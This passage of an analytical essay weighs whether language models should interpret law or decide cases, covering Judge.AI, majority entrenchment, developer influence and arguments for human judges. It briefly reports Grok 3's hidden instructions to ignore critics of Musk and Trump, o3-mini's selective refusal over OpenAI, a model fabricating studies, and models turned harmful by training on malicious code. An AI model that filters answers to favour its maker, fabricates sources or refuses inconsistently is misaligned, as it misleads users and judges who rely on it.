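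His argument in a separate concurring opinion fits the way models work. Models are trained on an enormous number of examples of people using words, so a model may be a good guide to how people normally use one. A judge who asks for a word's ordinary meaning wants the most common answer, although a preference for that answer is a weakness for most legal questions, because the parties may have wanted something unusual. At the Harvard panel, Frederick added that prediction is useful here if the training data include experiments on how people understand language.

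Newsom wrote only that textualists should "consider" whether models "might" help, and he repeated both words for emphasis. He doesn't think judges should ask ChatGPT the question they have to decide. He told the panel that doing so feels wrong and called this the "ick factor", and Frederick worried that it could raise constitutional problems. Newsom's proposal is at the lowest level of delegation, alongside looking in a dictionary.

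It may be hard to limit the model's role in this way. If a case depends on the meaning of one word, such as "landscaping", a judge who asks a model what it means is asking for most of the answer. Joel Erickson, who helped Chen design her experiment, also expects models to be inconsistent on such general questions, and critics doubt that a model's training text represents ordinary speakers. Chen suggests using models more cautiously. If many models agree under many different prompts, as they do that a car is a vehicle, the meaning may be clear. That would help a judge confirm an easy reading, but people seldom go to an appeal court over meanings that clear.

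### Kieffaber's machine judge

Jack Kieffaber, a Harvard Law School graduate, argues that textualists should go much further than Newsom. Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025) imagines a new democratic republic in 2030, where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask Judge.AI whether something they plan to do is legal. If they then do it and are prosecuted, the ruling will be the same. The country has no judges, lawyers or case law. Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the system works perfectly and to say whether they would call it a utopia or a dystopia.

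Kieffaber thinks a consistent textualist must call it a utopia, because the only real purpose of textualism is predictability. Predictability here means that each set of facts leads to one result, which a person can work out in advance from the rules. A despot who always favours himself isn't predictable in this sense, since he could change his mind tomorrow. Kieffaber argues that the other reasons for textualism either reduce to predictability or don't apply. People want the law to be legitimate so that others will obey it, and they want obedience because lawlessness is unpredictable. Democracy can't aim at moral goodness, he says, because a majority can pass any law, which leaves predictability as its aim. Arguments from the American Constitution don't apply to a new country. Since he regards human beings as the main source of unpredictability in law, he concludes that textualists should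 want to replace human judges. Anyone who objects that the results might be unjust is making a moral argument, which in his view textualists have given up the right to make.

He also points to progress in real models. The lawyer Adam Unikowsky asked a chatbot about seventy questions from a recent Supreme Court term, and by Kieffaber's account it gave many of the same answers as the Court. The result is impressive, but it measures agreement with human judges, whom Kieffaber wants to replace because he considers them arbitrary.

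Kieffaber's conclusion depends on predictability being the only goal, and there is good reason to doubt that. Suppose a state tossed a coin to decide whether each possible act was legal, published the results and always stuck to them. Everyone would know in advance what was legal, but few textualists would be satisfied, because the law would no longer depend on the legislature's words. Kieffaber avoids this problem by assuming that Judge.AI reads the law with perfect accuracy. But if accuracy matters in its own right, textualists want something besides predictability, and they can reject a predictable machine that misreads the law. His point about democracy doesn't show that predictability is the only goal either. A majority can pass bad laws, but people may still value making their own laws for reasons other than knowing what the laws will be.

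Judge.AI also needs somebody to establish the facts. The joiner could use it to learn in advance that late delivery is excused if the customer changes the drawings twice, but not whether a court would later believe that the café had done so. Many disputes are about this kind of factual question.

Existing models would also make it hard to guarantee that a court will be bound by an answer a model gave earlier. Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, a citizen could keep rephrasing a plan until the model approved it. Developers also update their models, and an update could reverse advice that people had already followed. To offer Kieffaber's guarantee, a state would have to keep running the old version despite its mistakes, or honour its answers after replacing it.

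## The case that model outputs entrench dominant views

A state that relied on Kieffaber's Judge.AI would give every citizen the same answer to the same question. Critics fear that this answer would repeat the dominant view, meaning the one most common in a language model's training text or most favoured in post-training, and that heavy use of models would make that view harder to change.

Critics often treat four separate claims as one. The first is that the training text over-represents some languages, groups and periods. The second is that a model which always gives the likeliest answer will express only the majority view. The third is that post-training adds the developer's preferences. The fourth is that later models and judges will learn from model-written decisions, so the law may stop changing. These problems need different remedies, and the claims can conflict because a developer's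 preferences may differ from the majority's. Researchers who study why models give such similar answers also distinguish between causes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists earlier work that attributes the similarity to model-written training data, post-training and a lack of variety in the original text.

### Skewed training text

People who write a lot online are not a random sample of the public. In *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out that models learn from sites such as Reddit and GitHub, where people may not use words as the law does. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) cite a comparison with opinion surveys in which models represented people over 65 poorly. Training data can also contain more old text than new. If a legislature changed the rule on late delivery tomorrow, decades of awards under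 the old rule would remain in it.

A smaller, specialised dataset has the same problem. Omer Er, a New York lawyer, told Mealey's International Arbitration Report that the past awards used to build the AI Arbitrator carry the arbitrators' biases into the system, and that it could suppress legal arguments that don't appear in those awards.

Resnik's argument goes further, because it would apply even to a perfectly representative sample. He uses "bias" in a broader sense than error that leans one way. For him it measures how little the case in hand changes the answer:

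bias = 1 / D( P(answer | case) ‖ P(answer) )

Here D measures how far the model's probabilities move when it reads the case. If a model favours insurers by 60 to 40 both before and after reading the case, D is zero and the bias is infinite. If the case moves the model to 95 to 5, D is about 0.33 and the bias is about 3. Bias in this sense can be harmless, since any useful decision-maker starts with some expectations. It becomes harmful when the answer depends on information the decision-maker shouldn't use, such as a person's sex.

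Resnik then argues that harmful bias is inherent in how developers build these models. To match human text well, a model has to pick up the habits of thought behind it, including stereotypes, which training can't separate from acceptable patterns, as his "nurse" example showed. Keeping only what belongs to a word's meaning wouldn't help, because it would also remove useful facts. For example, the fact that nurses often wear blue at work isn't part of what "nurse" means, but there is nothing wrong with using it to guess who is a nurse.

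Deleting offensive sentences won't solve the problem either, because models also learn indirect associations. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention together. Both often appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can still connect them. A model could learn a stereotype in the same way, even after a developer had removed every sentence that stated it.

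Resnik thinks post-training can only partly offset the biases in the training corpus. It replaces the biases of an enormous number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, and social norms may change faster than developers can release models. Developers also have to limit how much post-training changes a model, or the model loses much of what made it useful. The side effects are hard to predict. Resnik cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, including marriage.

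These are good reasons to doubt that a developer can remove every harmful bias, but they don't establish that harmful bias is inevitable. Human text contains a lot of criticism of stereotypes, so a model might learn which associations people condemn. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn this distinction, and he reports finding hardly any systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory. His conclusion depends on developers' current practice of training one general-purpose model on a huge, mostly unselected body of text. He accepts that the conclusion could change if their methods do.

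### How 60 per cent becomes 100

Suppose insurers and their customers keep going to court over the same ambiguous clause, and judges have read it in the insurer's favour in 60 per cent of past cases. If a model decides these disputes by choosing the most likely reading, the insurer wins every time. Customers go from winning 40 per cent of cases to winning none, even though judges' views of the clause haven't changed.

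The size of this effect depends on the temperature setting. If a model's probabilities match the past rulings, the insurer's share at temperature T is

0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

This gives 60 per cent at a temperature of 1, 69 per cent at 0.5 and 84 per cent at 0.25, rising towards 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero. A temperature of 1 would preserve the split, but each customer's claim would then depend on a random draw, which is hardly fairer.

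Developers also have a reason to prefer the unanimous version. If they score a model by how often it agrees with a past ruling picked at random, a model that always favours the insurer scores 60 per cent, while one that favours the insurer 60 per cent of the time scores 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Something similar happens with survey questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined one international set and found that no answer had more than 60 per cent support in 56.8 per cent of question-and-country pairs. When researchers simply asked models to predict the spread of opinion, the models still put too much probability on one answer. These questions asked for opinions, though, whereas a court has to reach a single decision.

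The best reply to this criticism is that courts do the same thing. A court must give one answer, and when an appeal court settles what a clause means, a reading with 60 per cent support becomes the one applied in every case. Lawyers call this precedent. It gives customers with the same policy the same result, so supporters of delegation can fairly say that the critics are objecting to consistency.

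But an appeal court can choose the reading that 40 per cent of judges preferred. The count of past rulings is a weak reason to prefer either reading, since insurers may have won more often because they could afford better lawyers. An appeal court also hears both sides on the disputed point and gives reasons, and judges who disagree can publish a dissent. A model's default settles the question without anyone deciding to settle it. It also hides the disagreement among judges that might have prompted an appeal court to take the case.

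The 60 per cent figure may also reflect differences in the facts of the cases. If so, a good model would tell those cases apart, and customers would still win some. The argument applies only where judges disagree about the same facts.

### Pruss and Allen's case against counting readings

Even an accurate report of the majority's view may be a poor basis for a ruling. Pruss and Allen make this argument against Judge Newsom's proposal that judges use models to find the ordinary meaning of legal words. They use the familiar example of a park sign that bans vehicles, where somebody must decide whether the ban covers bicycles or baby strollers.

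Engel and McAdams, who support using models in this way, compared ChatGPT's answers with a survey of 2,800 English speakers about which objects are vehicles. They tried several prompts and settled on one that matched the survey fairly well. Pruss and Allen object that this doesn't discover meaning, because Engel and McAdams chose the right answers in advance and adjusted the prompt to reproduce them. There may be no such survey for a new legal term.

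Pruss and Allen also doubt that ordinary meaning is a measurable fact. Textualists usually define it as what a reasonable reader would understand, but deciding who counts as reasonable and how much context to include requires value judgements. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), textualist judges on the US Supreme Court disagreed about whether a 1964 ban on sex discrimination protects gay and transgender employees. Part of their dispute was whether it mattered what most Americans thought about homosexuality in 1964, and Pruss and Allen argue that no amount of data on word use could settle that.

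Pruss and Allen's last objection is that polling isn't judging. Chief Justice John Roberts mused in a hearing that the most useful method might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers of English. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge who adopted the result of such a poll would have abandoned the job, and that tossing a coin would remove the judge's personal bias just as well. They would accept a model's answer as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, but would never let a model decide whether a parent with a stroller had broken the rule.

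Newsom draws a similar line, but a later case of his shows how hard it is to maintain. In United States v. Deleon (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked three models what the phrase ordinarily means. Their definitions consistently required tangible force, which nearly settles whether pointing a gun counts. Newsom had reached the same view from dictionaries and his own intuition, so the models probably didn't change his mind, but they could sway a judge who was unsure.

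The objection to polling is stronger for statutes than for contracts. Statutes bind people who never agreed to them, and courts often have to protect those people from the majority. The café and the joiner chose their own words. If most people would read those words one way, they probably meant them that way, and an arbitrator who follows the common reading is enforcing the agreement between the café and the joiner.

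### What the developer adds

Curl and colleagues argue that asking a commercial model what a law means gives a private company influence over the answer. Developers can write hidden instructions, block some answers and choose the examples used in post-training. Users found that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had hidden instructions to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and said it had been reversed.

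Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies such as OpenAI. The model refused, but when they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. This is weak evidence that OpenAI intended to protect itself, because small changes in wording often alter a model's answers. The Grok case is better evidence that a single employee can change what a model tells all its users, including any judges.

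Post-training can have a large effect without any bad intent. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard mathematics. Training rewards some answers more than others but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. For two possible answers, the best solution is

odds after = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Take the insurance clause, where the original odds are 60 to 40. If raters slightly prefer answers that favour insurers, with a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 10, the insurer's share rises to 92 per cent. If they slightly prefer answers that favour customers, the customer's share rises from 40 to 83 per cent. Post-training can therefore offset the corpus, but it can also replace one near-unanimous answer with another. Even a narrow majority among the raters may be enough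 to produce the reward gap.

Training a model towards one side of a question can make it less likely to argue the other side when asked. This weakens the reply from supporters of delegation that users who want the minority reading only have to ask for it. Dierking and colleagues tested three models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favouring personal choice and one favouring the group. They trained copies of the models towards one side, then told them to answer from the other. Before this training, the models could argue for either side when told to. As it went on, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of instructions, even on topics that hadn't appeared in training.

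The models had mostly lost the ability to recognise which answer matched the requested view, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Extra training on recognition restored much of the lost flexibility and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged. The experiment deliberately used one-sided training, whereas commercial developers train for many goals at once, so it doesn't show that current products have this fault. Even so, a court can't assume a model will present the losing side's case well just because the prompt asks for it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites similar evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped versions of it.

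Developers could instead train models to represent several views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of how developers combine people's preferences, describes proposals to build a separate reward model for each part of the population. This might give an arbitrator better arguments from both sides. But if the model decides the case alone, somebody must still choose which view wins.

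It is also unclear whether post-training moves models away from ordinary usage, as Curl and colleagues claim. They note that some users think ChatGPT overuses "delve", a word more common in the business English of Nigeria and Kenya, where many of the workers who produced its post-training data live. But *Prompting from the bench* found that larger models trained to follow instructions best matched people's judgements about ordinary meaning. The match was moderate at best, and model size may explain part of it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training mainly distorts how models interpret ordinary language.

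Judges already rely on clerks and on privately published dictionaries. Curl and colleagues answer that judges choose and employ their clerks, and that a dictionary can't apply a definition to the facts of a case. Both differences are real, but a court could narrow them by running its own fixed copy of an open-weight model with published instructions. The developer could then no longer change the answers between cases, although the effects of the original post-training would remain.

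### Value choices that nobody sees

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked two models whether the Third Amendment to the US Constitution would stop the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house. The amendment bars the government from housing soldiers in private homes in peacetime without the owner's consent. GPT-4o answered that it wouldn't, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered that it would, because the amendment protects homes from the government in general.

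Judges disagree about whether to follow a law's literal words or its purpose, and either answer is defensible. But each model presented its answer confidently, and a judge who had used only one would not have known there was a choice. Coan and Surden conclude that someone or something still has to select the method of interpretation, whether the judge specifies it in the prompt or leaves it to the model. They call this the "law of conservation of judgment". Even asking the model to pick the best method is a choice. Someone or something also has to decide how clear a meaning must be before it binds a court, and which side has to prove its reading.

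Coan and Surden also had both models decide two Supreme Court disputes, one over abortion and one over affirmative action in university admissions. With no method specified, both models upheld the existing rights to abortion and affirmative action. When the prompt briefly told them to follow the original public meaning of the Constitution, both did the opposite. They also changed their answers every time the researchers presented standard counterarguments. This was a small demonstration on 2024 models, but it shows how much the decision can depend on whoever writes the prompt.

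Human judges also hide value choices, sometimes from themselves. Coan and Surden don't oppose using models, but recommend asking them for several readings and the assumptions behind each, which exposes those choices. This works well for an arbitrator who wants advice, but it doesn't help when the model decides alone, because it must then pick one of its own readings. Their argument refutes the claim that a model is neutral, but someone who supports using models because they are cheap or consistent can accept all of it.

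### When model-written decisions become the record

The Supreme Court ruled the opposite way in both cases, ending the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 and race-conscious admissions in 2023. Judges who had adopted the models' default answers would have left the law as it was. Coan and Surden had expected the models to tend to follow precedent, because they predict text from past text. But the prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to answer "based on the state of the law as of June 1, 2022".

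If judges and later models learn from decisions that models wrote, the effect could build up. Suppose models draft half of all rulings on the insurance clause and always choose the majority reading. Suppose too that the judges who write the other half divide in the same proportions as last year's rulings. If s is the share that models draft, the minority reading's share m changes each year as follows:

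m next year = (1 − s) × m this year

With s at one half, the minority reading falls from 40 per cent to 20, then 10, then 5. If judges keep their own views despite the trend, it falls to 20 per cent and stays there. The danger therefore depends on how much people copy the record as well as on what the models write.

Courts could slow this process by labelling model-drafted rulings so that developers can leave them out of the training data. Keeping model outputs out of post-training data is harder. Curl and colleagues report that models already write a growing share of it.

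Legislatures can still rewrite the law, and lawyers can put new arguments directly into the documents that a model reads. In Coan and Surden's demonstration, the models stopped following precedent whenever someone argued against it. That counts against the fear that models will keep the law from changing, although it suggests that they might change it for poor reasons. None of these critics cites an area of law that has stopped developing because models write its decisions, so this part of their case remains a prediction.

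### How to test the four claims

The same ambiguous clause could help to separate the claims, because each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text is skewed | Errors lean against groups, languages and periods with little text, and shrink when developers add more | The errors stay the same after the text changes |
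| The likeliest answer wins | Where judges split 60 to 40 on the same facts, the model takes the majority reading nearly every time | The model's answers split about 60 to 40 |
| Developers add their preferences | Answers shift after post-training or a change in hidden instructions, and different developers' models lean differently | Answers are the same before and after post-training |
| Model-written rulings freeze the law | Minority readings and changes of direction become rarer in courts that use models heavily than in similar courts that don't | The two groups of courts change at the same rate |

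Resnik's stronger claim predicts that correcting a harmful bias in one place will leave it, or create another, somewhere else. Outsiders can compare a model before and after post-training only if the developer releases both versions, as some makers of open-weight models do. The comparison between courts requires a record of which rulings a model drafted, and the current disclosure policies of the California courts that use Learned Hand would not produce one.

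## The case for keeping some decisions human, whatever the accuracy

Better training data and more careful post-training might one day remove the faults that these critics find in models. Some scholars would still object to letting a model judge people, even if it applied the law correctly in every case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, accept that humans can catch some errors that machines miss, but they expect this defence of human judgement to weaken as the technology improves, so they look for one that would not.

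A useful test of each argument is whether it would still hold if the machine never made a mistake. Several that sound like matters of principle would be weaker, because they are partly about error.

### Reasons from someone who must answer for them

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) imagine a taxpayer who receives a bill for $100,000. The tax authority doesn't know exactly how its new AI system found the debt, but assumes the system makes no calculation errors and has no human biases. They also imagine a judge who gives someone convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended. She says her AI system balances the aims of punishment in a way that is unknowable but reliable.

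Hartzog and Silbey call both decisions arbitrary because nobody can explain them or tell whether the system would treat a similar person the same way. Without an explanation, they argue, the people affected can't hold anyone to account. They also argue that questions such as whether a defendant has taken responsibility for the crime need human judgement about a particular story, which statistics can't replace. But a model that always applied the law correctly would treat similar people alike and, by assumption, recognise real remorse, so only the objection about accountability would remain.

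Even that complaint needs refining, because a language model would give the taxpayer pages of reasons. Those reasons might not be what produced the bill, but as the dice experiment showed, the reasons people state may not be what produced their decisions either.

A human judge is personally answerable for her reasons. If she excuses the joiner's late delivery because the café changed the drawings, she has to apply the same rule in later cases like it or explain why not. The parties usually can't sue her, but colleagues and higher courts can criticise her by name, and she has a reputation and a career to lose, which a model does not.

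Hartzog and Silbey make a related point about courage, citing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. A perfectly accurate warning system would have made his courage unnecessary, so the example doesn't count against an accurate machine. Their point is stronger where the machine is accurate but the law is bad. A judge can resign over an unjust law or attack it in a ruling. A model could write the same attack, but it would carry less weight because the model risks nothing by writing it.

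Supporters of delegation can reply that accountability doesn't require a person to decide each case. A court that adopts a model could publish the model's error rates, compensate people who are wronged and stop using the model if it performs badly. The joiner would then have someone to complain to, but nobody who had considered the case and could explain why the joiner lost. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the losing side is owed an explanation from such a person. The argument that it is owed one is much more persuasive for someone facing prison than for the joiner, who may care only about the size of the bill.

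The assumption of perfect accuracy also fails where the law leaves a choice. If a judge may properly impose anything from ten months to three years, no single sentence in that range is the correct one, and the choice depends on someone's values. Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge in a footnote that AI may shift human judgement from people who know the field to people who design the system, instead of removing it. A defendant could reasonably object that the designers never heard the case, even if every sentence the system produced was lawful.

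### A judge who could stand in the defendant's place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their own defence of human judgement on what they call role-reversibility. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, so that the two sides could in some meaningful sense swap places. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day face a theft charge. This possibility encourages the juror to think "there but for the grace of God" and makes the verdict a form of self-rule.

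Their main example is the criminal jury. They claim that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though not that it is why juries began. A machine can't be a defendant, so they conclude, half jokingly, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The idea fits juries better than it fits many judges. An American immigration judge will almost certainly never have to apply for asylum. The requirement is weak if a remote possibility of swapping places is enough, but many human judges also fail it if they must face a real prospect of the same treatment. Sharing the human condition doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. In Miami, an asylum applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

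Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that role-reversibility is necessary when humans judge. But he argues that it matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in another way. Suppose the end is to stop a ruling class from imposing punishments it will never suffer. A machine has no class interest, so the danger would come from the people who write the laws and train the model. If they had to live under the model's rulings like everyone else, the main purpose of role-reversibility might still be achieved.

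This reply fails if judgement by an equal is valuable in itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to think it is, since they appeal to self-rule, and no comparison of outcomes could prove them wrong.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, extend the argument to mercy. They say that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. The last claim is surprising, since a developer could easily train a model to shorten the sentences of defendants who show remorse. One defence is that a reduction which follows automatically is just part of the normal sentence, and that mercy requires someone who could have insisted on the full punishment and chose not to.

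However, when judges are free to be merciful, some defendants benefit and others with an equal claim don't, which is a form of noise. In a civil dispute, mercy also costs the other side money, since an arbitrator who excused the joiner out of sympathy would be giving away compensation owed to the café. The argument therefore applies mainly to criminal punishment.

### Democratic procedures and the losing side

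In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) examine projects that use models in collective decisions, for example to summarise public consultations or find statements that most people can accept. They judge the projects against six democratic values, three of which matter regardless of results. Equality means every citizen has an equal say over how the state uses its power. Authorisation means officials act with the citizens' permission and answer to them. Participation means people can take part in politics, which some philosophers consider part of a good life.

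The other three values are benefits that democracy produces. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result, opponents who deal with each other may change their minds, and the public's combined knowledge improves decisions.

Voting shows most clearly why an accurate prediction might not be enough. Researchers have used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, with the aim that the models could eventually stand in for voters. Lazar and Manuali think that the experiment is worth running and that such models might represent people more faithfully than politicians do. But even if a model predicted a voter's choice perfectly, the voter would have taken no part in the decision and would have missed the chance to reconsider after arguing with people on the other side.

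Lazar and Manuali's argument about the losing side applies more directly to courts. Everyone can see how the votes led to the result in a majority vote, but people who lose because of a model's verdict can't inspect or repeat the process, or rule out bias or tampering. In the Generative Social Choice project, 84 per cent of participants said that a statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder to please if the stakes were higher, and participants might have preferred other statements.

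But Lazar and Manuali themselves classify acceptance by the losers as a benefit of democracy, not as one of the values that matter apart from results. If people came to trust models' verdicts more than judges' rulings, this argument would support using the models. The losing side in court can't inspect a judge's mind either. They can watch the hearing, read the ruling and appeal, and a court that used a model could offer a version of each.

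The democratic argument is also weaker for private disputes. The café and the joiner aren't governing anyone, and they care more about getting the bill right than about exercising civic virtue. The argument is stronger when applied to the decision to let models judge at all, because that changes how the state uses its power over everyone. A court that bought a drafting tool and gradually let it settle cases would have made that change without asking the public.

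Lazar and Manuali would keep models well away from formal democratic decisions, but they think models could usefully translate or simplify official documents and give people complex advice that they can't easily find on government websites.

### How institutions lose the ability to judge

Hartzog and Silbey worry most about AI's long-term effect on institutions such as courts and universities. When a model seems good enough, pressure to save money leads an institution to replace people with the model. Experienced staff no longer practise their skills or pass them on to successors, who would have adapted them to new circumstances. The institution then has a system built from past data and fewer people who can tell when that system is out of date.

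They argue that this happens whether the model is right or wrong, because its errors harm the people the institution serves and its successes make the staff less skilled and less valued. They also think that people stop regarding rules as legitimate when the rules are hidden in a system that nobody can question. They therefore call current AI systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions.

A model could decide every case correctly for twenty years and still leave a country with nobody able to judge a kind of case the model had never handled. In *What a difference a year makes*, the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos (2025) similarly worries that human thought may have little influence on the law of the future if people can no longer check what a machine decides.

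The evidence is much weaker than "death sentence" suggests. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less mental effort into their work when they used generative AI, but that is weak evidence about judges. They also cite reports that Elsa, an AI tool at the US Food and Drug Administration, invented studies. Inventing studies is a serious failure of accuracy, so it isn't evidence against an accurate machine.

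The loss of skill isn't inevitable either. A court could reserve a share of its ordinary cases for human judges, who would stay in practice and provide a check on the model. The parties in those cases would wait longer, and the court would have to explain why.

### When the human decision is late, unaffordable or careless

All these arguments compare a machine with a judge who listens, gives reasons and answers for them, but many people don't get such a judge. Vos says that an AI could assess personal injury damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be more like two years. The injured person receives neither damages nor reasons during that wait.

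The number of disputes makes this hard to fix. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), Vos puts it at about 15 million a year in England and Wales, large and small. He points out that when Parliament set up the present civil system in 1873, the population was about 23 million and justice was mostly for those who could afford it. People now expect it to be equally available to everyone. He also expects more claims, because chatbots can turn a pile of documents into an arguable case for free.

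This reply works well against arguments about reasons and accountability, since someone who never reaches a hearing gets neither. But it doesn't show that a machine is the only remedy, because the state could pay for more judges. Cheap machine decisions might reduce the pressure to do that. People with money could still hire a human arbitrator, while everyone else would get the model. Those who got the model might be better off than they are now, but the courts would be further from the equal justice that Vos describes.

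Careless human decisions are more awkward for defenders of human judgement, because they can meet most of the formal requirements those defenders set. The Israeli parole judges were accountable people, but they gave each prisoner only a few minutes. Defenders can reply that they want human judgement done properly, but they then need to say what a court should do when it can't afford that, and which cases should go to the judges it has.

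### Vos's conditions for giving up a human judge

Vos (2026), the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, proposes a position between the two sides. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, he predicts that cost will lead courts to use machines for routine decisions, and that dedicated programs will decide many such cases as reliably as human judges. He again suggests using them to assess personal injury damages. A group of French academics from Le Club des Juristes has also recommended considering algorithms for this work, which they see as largely mechanical once a machine has the relevant past awards.

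The evidence does not yet support his prediction about reliability. In a speech five weeks later, *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he acknowledged that developers had not yet created the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias.

Vos would let people give up a decision by a human judge only with their fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate followed by legislation. He would keep final appeals about a person's basic legal rights with human judges. He treats courts differently from government offices because courts are the last resort. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but that person can challenge the result in court. Sinha (2026) reports in *UK judge says AI will decide cases* that by August 2026 Vos was giving lawyers in Sydney the same warning about consent.

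Some of Vos's reasons for keeping decisions human depend on the risk of error. He says a wrong final ruling usually can't be corrected, which wouldn't matter if the machine were never wrong. Elsewhere he argues from principle that people have a fundamental right to have other humans determine final outcomes unless they accepted another method in advance. He also says machines decide in seconds, while people may need months to accept bad news. That is a good reason to have human advisers, but it doesn't show that the judge must be human. Vos thinks younger people are less hostile to machine decisions, and if he is right, arguments from public acceptance will weaken.

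Requiring consent lets the café judge whether a quick decision suits its own dispute, but the café can't judge what will happen to the law if a million other businesses make the same choice. If the critics of dominant views are right about models keeping the law from changing, or Hartzog and Silbey are right about lost expertise, the harm would fall on people who never consented, and a legislature is better placed than the café to weigh it.

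The human appeals Vos proposes would also protect fewer people than they seem to, because few people would pay for one in a small dispute. He recognises that deciding which cases should go to a human would be difficult, and that checking everything a machine does would take time and money. "Basic legal rights" is also a vague limit. A tenant could lose their home over a seemingly routine claim for a few hundred pounds of unpaid rent.

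Vos expects parties to accept machine decisions automatically once they realise how much quicker and cheaper these are. That is hard to reconcile with his demand that people give up a human judge "with their eyes open".

### How free is consent to an AI arbitrator?

Vos considers arbitration an easier case. The parties can already agree on the procedure and the law that will govern their dispute, so he sees no great problem if they also agree to let a machine decide it. A defendant in court has made no such agreement and might justly claim a right to a human judge. He expects clauses providing for AI arbitration to spread because businesses will choose the cheapest option, and he isn't too worried about it.

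This argument is convincing when two small businesses agree to AI arbitration after their dispute has begun. The café and the joiner would then know what the dispute was about and how much was at stake, and either could insist on a human. The AI Arbitrator's opt-in rule gives them this choice, but a party who benefits from delay will refuse to opt in.

Consent means less when people give it in a standard contract, before any dispute arises. Suppose a furniture company has 10,000 customers, and a clause in its contract sends disputes to a model the company chose. One in fifty customers ends up in a dispute, and a human arbitrator would award each of them $500 more than the model would. When customers sign, the clause costs each of them an average of $500 / 50, or $10, so few will think it worth reading carefully or hiring a lawyer to explain. The company expects 200 disputes, so the clause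 is worth $100,000 to it. Customers could therefore sensibly ignore a clause that the company has a strong incentive to write in its own favour.

Vos cites eBay as an example of public acceptance. The site claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year, and he very much doubts that humans decide them. If a senior judge has to guess, many buyers and sellers probably don't know either, and people can't give informed consent to something they don't know about. They may still be content, since the alternative for a £50 purchase is often to write off the money. That is a good reason to let eBay keep offering the service, but it doesn't show that users knowingly gave up a human decision.

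A legislature could make consent freer by making AI clauses binding only if the weaker party confirms them after a dispute begins. It could also require companies to offer a human arbitrator at no extra charge to any customer who asks. Both rules would reduce the savings, and a company might respond by raising its prices. Neither rule seems necessary between two large firms with lawyers.

### What European law requires

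Vos says English courts can't replace human judges with machines unless Parliament changes the law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also entitles everyone to a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks a machine probably can't count as such a tribunal, but he acknowledges that others disagree.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Vos says this "seemingly" prevents automated decisions about a person's legal rights. Because of the word "solely", the protection depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. The rule would protect hardly anyone if a judge could always satisfy it by signing whatever a model drafts. The right belongs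 only to individuals, so a café that trades as a company couldn't rely on it.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems connected with the administration of justice as high-risk. Article 14 will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

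Vos warns that British courts could discourage European investment if they used AI in ways that broke Article 14, even though Britain has left the EU. He also expects pressure to amend these European rules, because human oversight of every step would use up much of the time and money that machines are supposed to save.

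## Are models less biased than the people they would replace?

Vos expects machines to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. To do that, a model has to ignore facts that shouldn't affect the result, and researchers have begun to test whether models do this better than people. They give a model a written case that earlier experimenters gave to judges or volunteers, change one irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes. The results so far depend on the kind of bias. Leading models from 2024 and 2025 mostly ignored how likeable a party was, but irrelevant numbers and the order of the material still shifted models' answers in 2026. Tests of how models treat men and women, or different ethnic groups, have produced conflicting results about who benefits.

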